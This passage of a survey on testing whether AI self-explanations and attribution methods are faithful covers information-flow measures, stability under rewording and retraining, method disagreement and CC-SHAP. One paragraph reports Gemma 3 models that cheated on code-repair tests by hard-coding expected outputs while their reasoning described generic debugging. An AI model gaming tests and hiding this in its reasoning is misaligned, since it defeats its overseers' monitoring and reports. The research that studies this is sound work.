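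The method has limited range because it needs access to the weights and a round of fine-tuning for every sentence, and it works better for facts than for arithmetic. It also tests something different from the corruption tests. The modified model answers without writing any reasoning, so a changed answer shows that the model uses the knowledge the sentence expresses, but doesn't show that it uses the sentence itself.

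### Measuring the flow of information

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, avoid designing a new intervention for each task. They treat the prompt P, the chain of thought C and the answer A as points on a route. In faithful reasoning, whatever matters in the prompt reaches the answer through the chain of thought. In unfaithful reasoning, some of it takes a shortcut from the prompt to the answer. They look for three properties:

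- Sufficiency: the chain of thought leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so H(A | C) is low.
- Completeness: once the chain of thought is known, the prompt adds almost nothing, so I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: changing the chain of thought changes the answer.

They estimate sufficiency with a separate language model that reads only the chain of thought. They use two sets of measures for the other two. The first blocks the model's attention to the prompt or to the chain of thought while it produces the answer, and measures how far the answer probabilities shift. The second computes the gradient of the answer's loss for every token and totals the shares for the prompt and the chain of thought separately. This second set applies gradient attribution to a model's own reasoning, and it still describes only the effect of very small changes.

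To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues ran the hint test on Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B with difficult science questions, and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four other language models classified the reasoning as acknowledging the hint's influence in 89.4% of these cases for Qwen and 54.3% for DeepSeek. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the sufficiency measure and both gradient measures. On the attention-blocking measure of necessity, however, DeepSeek scored as significantly more faithful, contradicting the hint test. The attention-blocking measure of completeness became unstable when the model was nearly certain of its answer, as trained models often are.

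This is weak evidence, because with only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness has an even chance of ranking them correctly. Testing many questions shows that the difference between the models is real, but it doesn't show that faithfulness causes it. For example, the gradient shares are sums over tokens, so a model could get a better score just by writing longer reasoning.

Jia and colleagues trained Gemma 3 models to repair faulty code and rewarded them for passing a set of visible tests. The models learned to cheat by hard-coding the expected outputs. After ordinary training, the hard-coding almost never appeared in their reasoning, which described generic debugging instead. In one variant, only chain-of-thought tokens contributed directly to the weight updates. Those models still cheated, but the hard-coded outputs usually appeared in their reasoning, and the sufficiency and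 completeness measures improved.

In the examples that Jia and colleagues print, however, the improved reasoning contains a draft of the code the model then submits. The draft helps anyone monitoring for cheating, but it also makes the answer easy to predict from the text, which is leakage again. The mathematics allows this because I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C). A chain of thought consisting only of the answer would get perfect scores for both sufficiency and completeness. Lanham and colleagues left the last few sentences of the reasoning out of their paraphrasing test because their model almost always stated its answer there. Evaluators using the information-flow measures should likewise remove any statement of the answer before scoring the rest.

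## Measuring stability under rewording, resampling and retraining

It is a reason for concern if a trivial change to the input changes the explanation but not the model's output. Researchers tested attribution methods for this problem by changing an image slightly and recomputing the saliency map. To test a self-explanation, an evaluator can reword the input, reword the request for an explanation, draw another sample or retrain the model. A changed explanation may still be faithful, however, because the factors behind the model's output may have changed too.

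### How far a saliency map can move

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, added faint random noise to 512 photographs that a classifier had labelled correctly. The classifier's labels stayed the same, but on average fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000, whether the scores came from the gradient, integrated gradients or a related method, DeepLIFT. Noise designed to change the attribution map had a larger effect. On a photograph of a trailer truck, it shifted the highest scores to a cloud above the truck. A doctor who used such a map to decide where to take a biopsy could sample the wrong tissue.

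Yeh and colleagues measure this kind of instability with max-sensitivity, the largest change in an explanation over all inputs y within a small distance r of the original input x:

max-sensitivity = max ‖Φ(y) − Φ(x)‖, over all y with ‖y − x‖ ≤ r

Φ(x) is the list of attribution scores for x. In practice, the evaluator samples many nearby inputs and takes the largest change among them, so the true maximum may be higher.

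The gradient of the toy diagnosis score is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for every patient, so its max-sensitivity is 0, the best possible value. But a method that wrongly returned (0.1, 0.3, 0.6) for every patient would also get 0, as would any method that gives the same explanation for every input. A stability score therefore means little without a measure of fidelity such as infidelity, which measures the error in the output changes that the attribution scores predict.

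Making an explanation more stable can also make it more faithful. Yeh and colleagues smoothed attributions by averaging them over noisy copies of the input, as SmoothGrad does. On handwritten digits, this improved both measures (lower is better for each):

| Method | Max-sensitivity | After smoothing | Infidelity | After smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.86 | 0.23 | 4.12 | 1.84 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.77 | 0.22 | 2.75 | 1.52 |
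| Guided Backpropagation | 0.85 | 0.23 | 4.13 | 1.84 |

Smoothing helps when attribution scores vary much more between neighbouring inputs than the model's output does, because averaging cancels some of the errors. Too much smoothing would make the map nearly constant. On ImageNet, smoothing the gradient halved its max-sensitivity but lowered infidelity only from 0.25 to 0.24. The method with the lowest infidelity there (0.04) had the highest max-sensitivity (1.33), so ranking methods by stability alone would have put the most faithful one last.

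### Comparing the factors cited

Words can't change by a tiny amount, so the counterpart for text uses rewordings that keep every fact:

1. Write several rewordings of the input.
2. Get the model's decision and explanation for each.
3. Keep the rewordings that leave the decision unchanged.
4. List the factors that each explanation cites.
5. Compare the lists in pairs.

A simple measure for the last step is set overlap, the number of factors in both lists divided by the number in at least one. If one explanation cites age and chest pain and another cites age and cholesterol, the overlap is 1/3.

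Suppose three models all follow the toy rule, in which age alone decides the diagnosis. Each explains a positive diagnosis for four wordings of the same patient's record:

| Model | Factors cited for each of the four wordings | Average overlap |
|---|---|---|
| A | Age; age; age and chest pain; age | 0.75 |
| B | Chest pain and cholesterol, every time | 1 |
| C | Age, chest pain and cholesterol, every time | 1 |

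Model A gets the lowest score, although it mentions the factor that matters every time. Model B never mentions that factor and scores perfectly. So does Model C, which writes boilerplate such as "This diagnosis reflects the patient's age, chest pain and cholesterol."

One remedy for boilerplate is to report stability together with a test of whether the explanations help an observer predict other decisions. Model A's explanations would mostly pass, Model C's would barely help the observer, and Model B's would mislead. Subtracting the overlap between explanations for different patients would work less well, because a faithful explanation of the toy model cites age for every patient and would lose as much as the boilerplate.

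The evaluator should also report how many rewordings changed the decision. If half did, the remaining half may make the model look better than it is.

### Why similar wording is a poor measure

Comparing the wording of explanations is easier than listing the factors they cite, but wording can differ when the reasons are the same. For example, "The patient is elderly" and "At 72, the risk is high" both cite age. Explanations can also make opposite claims with exactly the same words, as in "Age decided this, not cholesterol" and "Cholesterol decided this, not age."

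Embeddings, which represent a text's meaning as a list of numbers, don't reliably solve the problem. In *LExT*, Shailya, Rajpal and colleagues (2025) used BERT embeddings to compare model explanations with expert ones, where a similarity of 1 is a perfect match. A blank explanation scored 0.31. Gibberish about a chat session and an essay scored 0.88 against an explanation of pain relief for broken ribs. Weighting the score by shared medical terms reduced the gibberish's score to 0.

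Their stability measure is 1 minus the variance of the similarity to the expert explanation over five runs. In one example, the similarity was 0.87 on the first run and 0.32 on the fifth, when the model wrote nonsense. If the other three runs had matched the first, the stability would still have been about 0.95. The measure also can't detect that the model gave different reasons in different runs if its explanations are equally similar to the expert's.

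Listing the factors avoids these problems, but using a language model to list them adds variation of its own. *From Judgments to Issues* (2026) used a language model to extract legal issues, and the references cited for them, from court judgments. Two runs of the same model agreed less than two human experts did. The F1 score, a measure of overlap, was 78.3% for the model and 88.1% for the experts on issues, and 73.2% and 97.1% on references. An evaluator should therefore run the extractor twice on the same explanations. If the two sets of lists overlap by only 80%, a similar overlap between the explanations for two rewordings doesn't show that the explanations are unstable.

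### Separating four sources of variation

An explanation can change because of the input's wording, the request for an explanation, random sampling or the random seed used in training. Repeated runs can separate these sources:

| Source | What to vary | What to keep the same |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Nothing; send the same prompt many times | Input, request and model |
| Input wording | Rewordings of the input | Request and model |
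| Explanation prompt | Ways of asking for the explanation | Input and model |
| Training seed | Copies of the model trained with different seeds | Input, request and training data |

Sampling affects all four rows, so the evaluator should measure it first and then collect several explanations for each wording, request or seed. Suppose the average overlap is 0.80 between explanations for the same wording and 0.65 between explanations for different wordings. Sampling and extraction then reduce overlap by 0.20, and rewording reduces it by another 0.15. Without the repeated runs, the evaluator might attribute the whole 0.35 to rewording.

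Setting the temperature to 0, so that the model nearly always picks its most likely next word, removes most of the sampling variation. But it also hides the variation users will see if the deployed model runs at a higher temperature.

### Resampling and rewording

*Necessary or Sufficient?* shows that the measured variation depends heavily on the answer format. Models recommended a financial adviser for a client and listed the three factors that had influenced them most. When the query was repeated, 93% of the list positions changed if the models named the factors in their own words, compared with 24% if they had to choose from 18 fixed names. Some of the difference must come from paraphrasing, but a fixed list also gives a model fewer factors to choose from.

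The more repeatable lists were still often wrong. In 57.6% of the recommendations, changing a factor the model had left out altered the choice of adviser more often than changing the weakest factor it had listed.

Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested rewording and resampling separately on three GPT models, using arithmetic problems and common-sense questions. In one rewording, they changed how many peaches Steven "has" to how many he "possesses". Some explanations were lists of important words, which they compared by counting the words two lists shared. Others were chains of thought, which they compared by having a second model check whether each step in one had an equivalent in the other. They also asked the models how confident they were in their explanations, but the answers were nearly always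 high and therefore of little use.

They found that less variable explanations tended to be more faithful. For word lists, however, this result comes partly from the choice of tests. Their faithfulness test replaced the important words with synonyms and checked whether the new list contained the synonyms in the same positions. This also tests stability under rewording, so the two scores should agree to some extent even if neither measures faithfulness.

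Attributions also vary when the input is reworded. *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition* (2026) reports that a consistency score for BERT's attributions on film reviews fell from 0.110 to 0.095 after the reviews were paraphrased.

Training can make a model's explanations more consistent with its answers. Chen, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Consistent Natural-Language Explanations via Explanation-Consistency Finetuning*, give the example of a model that says sparrows can fly because all birds can, then says penguins can't. They had GPT-4 write follow-up questions to such explanations and Claude 2 answer them in line with the explanations, then trained Llama 2 13B on these questions and answers. They measured consistency as the share of follow-up answers that match what a reader of the explanation would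 expect. On seven datasets not used in training, consistency rose from 76.1% to 79.4% for related questions and from 73.7% to 77.1% for rewordings of the original question.

In one example from Chen and colleagues, the model correctly explained that one superhero film came out in 2014 and another in 2015. Training did not change this explanation, but it changed the model's answers to related questions, which raised consistency from 0.06 to 0.95. The explanation predicted the model's answers better because the answers had changed to match it. Chen and colleagues treat consistency and faithfulness as separate properties, and a higher consistency score does not show that the model has learned to report the reasons for its answers.

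### Changing the request for an explanation

Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked models to judge whether two records, such as two camera listings, described the same thing and to score how much each field had mattered. They used a plain prompt, one that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and one with ten worked examples. They compared the resulting rankings using Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs of fields in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. For example, the rankings "age, chest pain, cholesterol" and "age, cholesterol, chest pain" agree on two of three pairs, so tau is 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3.

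For ChatGPT-5, tau averaged about 0.6, so about 80% of the pairs were in the same order. Tau was lower for Claude 4.6 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 8B, often below 0.5. The temperature was 0 and results varied little between runs, so sampling probably explains little of the disagreement.

The models were also inconsistent across levels of detail. When Teofili and colleagues asked for a score for each word and averaged the scores within each field, the resulting ranking of fields often had almost no correlation with the ranking the model gave when asked about whole fields.

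These prompts asked for the decision and the explanation together, so a new prompt could have changed both how the model decided and how it explained the decision. To test only the explanation, an evaluator can keep the original answer in the conversation and reword the follow-up request for an explanation. This works for post-hoc rationales but not for chains of thought, which come before the answer.

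### Training the model again

The random seed determines choices made during training, such as the order of the examples. In *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 200 times to separate news from opinion, using the same 8,000 press articles and changing only the seed. They selected 100 models whose accuracies, from 95.0% to 95.7%, were too close to distinguish on the test set, and compared their attributions on texts that all 100 had classified the same way.

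The average correlation between the models' attributions was 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for another. On one news article, two of the models gave most weight to punctuation and conjunctions, while a third gave more weight to nouns such as "parties" and "government". Someone who had trained only one model would have seen only one of these maps and had no reason to suspect that the other models' maps would differ.

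*Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert, 2026) found that the variation depends on the task. When one class of sentences always contained "John" and the other always contained "James", attributions from 100 models were almost identical. When a random word replaced "James", each model's attributions for that class correlated at only about 0.7 with the average of the others. The models could recognise that class only by the absence of "John", and an attribution method can't highlight a missing word. Attributions were also more stable when models distinguished astrophysics abstracts from mathematics abstracts than in the news task, perhaps because the two sciences have such different vocabularies.

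The near-perfect agreement on "John" and "James" suggests that the attribution method does not produce large differences by itself. When a text contains many clues, equally accurate models may rely on different ones, so their attributions should differ.

Both studies measured attributions for text classifiers that don't write reasons, so the results don't show how much self-explanations vary between seeds. To find out, an evaluator could fine-tune several copies of an open language model on the same decisions and keep the copies with similar accuracy. On questions where the copies agree, the evaluator would compare how much explanations overlap between copies with how much repeated explanations from one copy overlap. Deleting the cited factors would then show whether copies that give different reasons also rely on different factors.

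### Searching for contradictions

Rewording tests usually report an average, but an evaluator can also search for the worst case, as max-sensitivity does. Camburu, Shillingford and colleagues (2019), in *Make Up Your Mind! Adversarial Generation of Inconsistent Natural Language Explanations*, looked for inputs that would make a model contradict its own explanations. The model judged whether one sentence implies another. The search had four steps:

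1. Take one of the model's explanations and write statements that contradict it, for example by removing "not".
2. Use a second model, trained to work backwards from explanations, to write a new second sentence that might lead to each statement.
3. Give the new pair of sentences to the original model.
4. Check whether its explanation is one of the contradictory statements, word for word.

The model explained one answer about a snowboarder with "Snowboarding is done outside" and another about the same snowboarder with "Snowboarding is not done outside." An automated search, which generated new inputs from 9,824 test examples, found 540 distinct pairs of contradictory explanations. In a sample of 100, 82% of the new inputs were realistic, which suggests about 443 genuine cases, or 4.5% of the test set. Three attempts to find contradictions by hand had found none. The search accepted only exact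 matches, so it would have missed contradictions that were worded differently.

A contradiction between explanations shows that something is wrong, but it doesn't identify the fault. Camburu and colleagues describe a model that detects a dog in a picture when asked about animals but misses it when asked about huskies. Its two explanations, that there is a dog and that there isn't, contradict each other, yet both are faithful. In their own experiment, a separate network chose the label from the explanation alone, so the contradictory explanations did determine the labels. The fault therefore lay at least partly in how the system reached its decisions.

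### When instability means unfaithfulness

Ghorbani and colleagues make a similar point about saliency maps. The gradient can be correct for both the original image and the noisy copy, in which case the two maps differ because the network itself is fragile.

A language model's reasons can also vary from run to run. Suppose a model always gives the toy patient a positive diagnosis, but bases it on age in 60% of runs and on chest pain in the other 40%. If it reports its reason correctly every time, the explanations from two runs will match only 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). If it always cites age, its explanations will always match but will be wrong in 40% of runs.

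Deletion can distinguish the two possibilities when the variation comes from the input's wording. Suppose the model cites only age for wording A and only chest pain for wording B. The evaluator removes each factor from both versions:

| Factor removed | Wording A | Wording B, if its explanation is faithful | Wording B, if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | Diagnosis changes | Diagnosis stays the same | Diagnosis changes |
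| Chest pain | Diagnosis stays the same | Diagnosis changes | Diagnosis stays the same |

If the explanations are faithful, they differ because the change in wording changed which factor the model used. The evaluator has then found a defect in the model's decisions, which a more stable explanation would have hidden.

To measure variation between samples, the evaluator can fix one answer in the conversation and sample many post-hoc explanations of it. The model has already given that answer, so its reasons for it can't vary between samples. If some explanations give age as the only reason and others give chest pain as the only reason, at least some of them are false. If some just mention age and others just mention chest pain, they may all be true but incomplete, and asking for a full account would help to show whether they are.

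## Interpreting disagreement between explanations

Two explanations of the same decision can also differ because they come from different methods. SHAP might rank age first while LIME ranks chest pain first, or a model might cite age in its chain of thought and cholesterol in a later rationale. These methods often measure different things, so whether two explanations agree is not enough to establish whether either is correct.

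### What counts as disagreement

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used attribution methods at American technology and finance companies. Almost always, 22 of them applied several methods to the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. They judged disagreement by which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the prediction. All but one thought the sizes of the scores couldn't be compared across methods, since methods like LIME and SHAP measure different things.

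Krishna and colleagues turned these answers into six measures. Suppose two methods rank four factors behind a diagnosis, where a plus means that the factor counts towards heart disease:

- Method A: age (+), chest pain (+), cholesterol (+), blood pressure (+)
- Method B: blood pressure (+), chest pain (−), age (+), cholesterol (+)

The first four measures compare the top three factors in each list, and the last two compare all four factors:

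| Measure | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Feature agreement | Factors in both top-three lists | 2/3 |
| Rank agreement | Shared factors in the same position | 1/3 |
| Sign agreement | Shared factors with the same sign | 1/3 |
| Signed rank agreement | Shared factors with the same position and sign | 0 |
| Rank correlation | Spearman correlation of the two rankings | −0.4 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | Pairs of factors in the same order | 1/3 |

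A feature agreement of 2/3 is the lowest possible value when two explanations each list three of the same four factors, because any two such lists share at least two. Random lists of k features out of n have an average feature agreement of k/n, which is 3/4 in this example. An agreement score is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the score expected by chance.

### How often attribution methods disagree

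Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP (a sampling version of SHAP), the gradient, gradient × input, integrated gradients and SmoothGrad. Their four datasets covered criminal defendants, German loan applicants, news articles and photographs.

For a neural network that rated defendants' risk of reoffending, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods had negative rank correlations on multiple defendants. Feature agreement looked better, but each list held five of only seven features, so random lists would have scored 0.71 on average. Disagreement was generally stronger on the loan data, which had 20 features. On the news articles, most pairs of methods had a rank agreement below 0.1 for the top 11 words.

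For photographs, agreement between methods depended on whether they scored regions of the image or single pixels. LIME and KernelSHAP both scored regions, and their rank correlation was 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, two gradient methods that scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The researchers then showed pairs of explanations to 25 people from universities and industry and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it appeared and gradient × input 7.0% of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recent its paper was. In another third, participants said that one explanation matched their intuition, which makes it more plausible but not necessarily more faithful.

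Fourteen of the participants had encountered disagreement between explanations in their own work. Half of them resolved it with personal rules of thumb, 36% had no way to resolve it, and the other two people suggested measuring fidelity. Krishna and colleagues combine the first two groups to report that 86%, or about 12 people, used arbitrary heuristics or didn't know what to do.

### Why correct explanations can disagree

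For the toy patient, the gradient ranked age first, but SHAP ranked chest pain first when nine in ten patients had the age factor. The rank correlation is only 0.5, but both rankings are correct because the gradient describes the effect of a small change, while SHAP describes a difference from the average patient.

Counterfactuals can disagree in the same way. In *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI*, Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou (2023) ran several counterfactual algorithms on one rejected loan application. One algorithm changed only the applicant's bank account status, another changed only their other investments, and a third changed all 14 features. If each change gets the loan approved, all three explanations are true.

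The choice between true explanations still matters. Goethals and colleagues point out that a bank could hide discrimination by picking a harmless explanation, or by rerunning a method with a random component until it returned a convenient one. A company could do the same with self-explanations by sampling several and showing the customer the most convenient one.

Agreement can be just as uninformative. Krishna and colleagues found that the gradient consistently agreed with SmoothGrad, and gradient × input with integrated gradients. SmoothGrad is an average of gradients, and the other two methods both multiply by the input. Because the methods in each pair share most of their arithmetic, their agreement is only weak evidence that either is correct.

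Disagreement between two explanations proves that one is wrong only when they predict different results for the same test. "Removing age would change the diagnosis" and "removing age would not change the diagnosis" can't both be true, and an evaluator can find out which is false by removing age and checking whether the diagnosis changes.

### Self-explanations and attributions

*Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* applied the measures from Krishna and colleagues to ChatGPT's explanations of 100 sentences from film reviews. ChatGPT gave every word a score, either before or after it judged the sentence. To test faithfulness, the researchers removed the highest-scoring words and measured the fall in the confidence that ChatGPT reported:

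| Source of the word scores | Scores before the answer | Scores after the answer |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| LIME | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| Occlusion | 0.15 | 0.20 |

Despite these similar results, every pair of methods disagreed strongly about which words mattered. The researchers suggest that their tests may have been too coarse to distinguish good explanations from bad ones. ChatGPT's confidence took only a few round values, such as 0.8 or 0.9, and often stayed the same when a word was removed. When ChatGPT gave the scores first, occlusion gave a score of exactly zero to 82.6% of words, or about 15 of the 18 in an average sentence. Any ranking of those 15 is arbitrary. ChatGPT's own scores had fewer than three distinct values per sentence. Some of the measured disagreement therefore comes from tied scores.

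Brandl and Eberle (2024), in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, compared sets of selected words instead of rankings. They asked Mistral, Mixtral and two Llama models to pick out the words behind their judgements of film reviews and of news articles about forced labour. They compared the models' words with words that people had marked and with the top words from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), an attribution method that passes the output score back through the network layer by layer.

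They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. If two explanations each select six words from a 20-word review and share four of them, they agree on 16 of the 20 words (four selected by both and 12 by neither), or 80%. The agreement expected by chance is 58%, so kappa is (0.80 − 0.58)/(1 − 0.58) = 0.52.

On the English reviews, kappa between people and the self-explanations was 0.53 to 0.60 for three of the models and 0.32 to 0.35 for Mixtral. Kappa between LRP and either people or the self-explanations was mostly around 0. On the news articles, kappa between people and the self-explanations was lower (0.06 to 0.44), and LRP again matched people at about the level of chance. Yet masking the words from any of the three sources lowered the probability of the model's answer by a similar amount.

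Brandl and Eberle found that LRP typically gave the most relevance to words in the instructions, such as the question or the definition of a category. LRP explains the effect of the whole prompt, whereas the model had been asked about the review. The low agreement comes at least partly from this difference in what was being explained, so it isn't good evidence that the self-explanations were false. Their match with people shows only that they were plausible.

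The comparison is cleaner on tabular data because both explanations score the same few columns. *Measuring What LLMs Think They Do* (2025) compares SHAP values with self-explanations on bankruptcies, loan repayments and expiring licences, and *Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) does so for credit risk. The three models in the first study had average ROC-AUC scores of 0.53 to 0.64, barely better than the 0.5 expected from guessing. Such models probably make little use of the textbook reasons for bankruptcy, so a textbook explanation from one of them is suspect.

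Teofili and colleagues, who asked models whether two records described the same thing, found a clearer advantage for attribution. They removed the top-ranked fields and measured how well the model still performed, so a lower score is better. Attribution methods scored below 0.1, and self-explanations scored 0.15 to 0.32. Counterfactuals that changed whole fields flipped the answer in 82% to 100% of cases when they came from outside methods and in 63% to 81% when they came from the models themselves.

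Part of this advantage arises because CERTA, one of the outside methods, changes a record until the answer flips, so its counterfactuals are bound to pass. The ChatGPT study similarly reported that occlusion did best on a test that removed one word, because occlusion defines importance as the effect of removing one word. A fairer comparison would use a kind of change that neither explanation had used.

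Teofili and colleagues also asked the models how they had produced their scores. ChatGPT-5 usually claimed to have run LIME, but several of its replies described the numbers as placeholders or the result of a rule of thumb. Claude 4.6 Sonnet described using a rule of thumb similar to LIME without running the algorithm itself. Llama 3.1 8B described different procedures for different records. Scores that share the format of an attribution therefore may not estimate the same quantity.

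### Disagreement among a model's own explanations

A model's feature scores can conflict with its own counterfactuals. Teofili and colleagues measured agreement between the two as the share of the total attribution score on the features that the counterfactual changes. For example, if a model gives a camera's name 0.7, its sensor 0.2 and its price 0.1, and its counterfactual changes the answer by changing only the price, the share is 0.1.

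Across three models and three prompts, the average share ranged from 0.06 to 0.78 for whole fields and from 0.03 to 0.25 for single words. At most 5% of the words that the counterfactuals changed were among the model's own top-ranked words.

The share can be low even when both explanations are correct. Suppose the toy model required a score of 0.95 for a positive diagnosis. A patient with all three risk factors scores 1.0, and removing cholesterol is the smallest edit that changes the diagnosis. Age contributes most to the score and cholesterol only 0.1, so the share is 0.1. A high share can also be uninformative, because a counterfactual that changes every feature always has a share of 1. The evaluator should run the model on the counterfactual before interpreting the mismatch.

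Chain of thought is harder to compare with rationales written after the decision, because writing the reasoning first can change the decision. ChatGPT classified 85% of the film sentences correctly when it scored the words before classifying, 88% when it scored them afterwards and 92% when it gave no scores. The researchers therefore treated the two orders as two different models. If the two prompts produce different reasons, the decisions may have had different causes.

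An evaluator can instead keep the chain of thought and the answer in the conversation and then ask the model for a rationale. This holds the decision constant, but the model can copy its earlier reasoning, so agreement means little. Deleting the chain of thought before asking prevents copying, but it also removes text that may have helped produce the answer. Disagreement is most informative when the chain of thought is kept, because the model could see its earlier reasons and still gave others.

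### Using attribution to compare an answer with its explanation

An evaluator can also use attribution to check whether a model's answer and its self-explanation depended on the same parts of the input. This means computing one attribution for the answer and another for the text of the explanation, rather than comparing the explanation's words with an attribution.

*Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales* (2020) tested models that wrote a label and a rationale together. It removed the input words that mattered most to the rationale and measured the label's accuracy. Accuracy fell more than in the baseline, but less than when the words that mattered most to the label itself were removed. The paper concluded that labels and rationales were associated. Association is a modest standard, since two outputs about the same sentence would usually depend on some of the same words.

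Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, turned the idea into a graded score called CC-SHAP:

1. Compute the SHAP value of each input token (a word or part of a word) for the model's answer.
2. Compute the SHAP value of each input token for every token of the explanation.
3. Divide each value by the sum of the absolute values, so that long and short outputs are comparable, and average over the tokens of the explanation.
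4. Take the cosine similarity of the two resulting lists.

The score is the cosine similarity between two lists of contributions. It runs from −1 to 1, and identical lists score 1. If the contributions of age, chest pain and cholesterol are (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) for the diagnosis and (0.2, 0.5, 0.3) for the explanation, the score is 0.30/(0.678 × 0.616) = 0.72.

Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models on five tasks, with 100 examples per task. The average scores for post-hoc rationales were all between −0.27 and 0.26, so the models generally used the input quite differently when answering than when explaining. The chat versions of Llama 2 and Mistral usually scored higher than the versions without chat training. For example, Mistral 7B's score rose from −0.08 to 0.18 on sentence pairs. Scores showed no trend with model size.

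They describe the scores for chains of thought and post-hoc rationales as very close, though individual results vary. On sentence pairs, the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model scored 0.15 for rationales and 0.11 for chains of thought. On questions about ambiguous pronouns, it scored 0.25 for rationales and 0.06 for chains of thought. Even equal scores would not mean that the two texts gave the same reasons, because each text is scored against the answer, not against the other text.

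### When the referees disagree

CC-SHAP takes about four minutes per example. Admoni, Amir and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say*, used two cheaper attribution methods, LIME and layer integrated gradients (LIG), to score 428,000 explanations of more than 85,000 answers. They sampled five explanations of each answer and used Spearman correlation to compare the attributions for the answer and the explanation. The average correlations for two Llama models were:

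| Questions | LIME, 8B model | LIME, 3B model | LIG, 8B model | LIG, 3B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common sense (ECQA) | 0.185 | 0.223 | 0.417 | 0.387 |
| Easy science (ARC-Easy) | 0.124 | 0.197 | 0.464 | 0.456 |
| Harder science (ARC-Challenge) | 0.115 | 0.184 | 0.449 | 0.414 |

With LIME, the smaller model's explanations were more consistent with its answers on all three sets of questions, but with LIG, the larger model's were. An evaluator who used only one of these methods would have reported a clear winner, but which model won would have depended on the method.

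The two methods also disagreed about individual explanations. On 10,880 common-sense questions, they ranked the same explanation first out of five about 20% of the time, and their top-three lists overlapped by about 60%. Two random rankings of five explanations would give the same figures, although Admoni and colleagues call this moderate agreement. Training a model to score better with one method mostly did not improve its score with the other.

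The measured gap between explanations also depends on the formula used to compare attributions. For the 8B model on common-sense questions, using LIME, the worst and best of five explanations averaged 0.05 and 0.32 by Spearman correlation but 0.077 and 0.087 by cosine similarity. Admoni and colleagues prefer Spearman because it separates explanations more sharply. In one example where the answer was "windy", the best explanation said that wind fills a boat's sails and scored 0.25, while the worst focused on calm seas and scored 0.08. But some of the spread may be noise, since noisy scores would differ even if the five explanations were equally good.

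Before using attribution to judge self-explanations, an evaluator should measure how well several attribution methods agree on the same model and task. If LIME and SHAP share 30% of their top features, a self-explanation that shares 30% with LIME agrees with it as much as SHAP does. A much lower overlap would be worth investigating. The next step is to remove the features on which the explanations differ, as Freedman and Toni did when a language model's stated reason conflicted with their regression.

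### Shared inputs and shared reasons

Parcalabescu and Frank call CC-SHAP a measure of self-consistency, not faithfulness. They argue that similar input contributions are necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient.

It is doubtful that they are even necessary. Suppose an old patient has normal blood pressure, and the contributions to a diagnosis of heart disease are 0.7 for age and −0.3 for blood pressure. A full explanation would be "The patient's age outweighs the normal blood pressure." Both age and blood pressure make these words more likely, so their contributions to the explanation might be 0.6 and 0.4, which gives a score of 0.55. An explanation that mentions only age, with contributions of 1 and 0, would score higher, at 0.92, even though it omits the evidence against the diagnosis.

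Similar input contributions are not sufficient to show that two explanations agree. "Her age raises the risk" and "Her age lowers the risk" both depend on the patient's age, but they give opposite reasons. Parcalabescu and Frank found that CC-SHAP scores hardly changed between runs even when the explanations did, because the input contributions stayed almost equal. They count this as an advantage over less stable tests, but it also suggests that the score may stay the same when the reasons change.

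Some reasons involve facts that are not in the input. *NeuroFaith* (2025) discusses a two-step reasoning question with the key words "father", "spouse", "Carol" and "Chomsky". To name the father of Carol Chomsky's spouse, a model would first have to work out who the spouse is. An explanation could name the wrong spouse and still depend on the same four words as the answer. The attributions for the explanation and the answer would then match, so the explanation would pass even though it misreported the intermediate step. Testing that step requires examining the model's internal states, or changing the intermediate fact and checking whether the answer changes accordingly.

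## Validating the faithfulness tests

A faithfulness metric, which is a test that scores explanations, can be wrong. When the same two language models were compared using LIME and layer integrated gradients, each method favored a different model. Blurring a saliency map could also improve its score without adding information about the network. Evaluators therefore need evidence that a metric scores faithful explanations above unfaithful ones before they use it.

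### The reliability of saliency metrics

Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where a test is valid if it measures what it should and reliable if its results are consistent. They couldn't check validity because the correct saliency maps are unknown. They checked reliability instead, since an unreliable metric can't be valid.

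They trained a small network on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, and scored the pixels of 10,000 test images with four attribution methods and an edge detector. One metric deleted pixels from the highest-scoring to the lowest and treated a fast fall in the network's confidence as good. Another deleted them in the opposite order, so a slow fall was good. A third changed one pixel at a time and correlated the effects with the pixels' scores.

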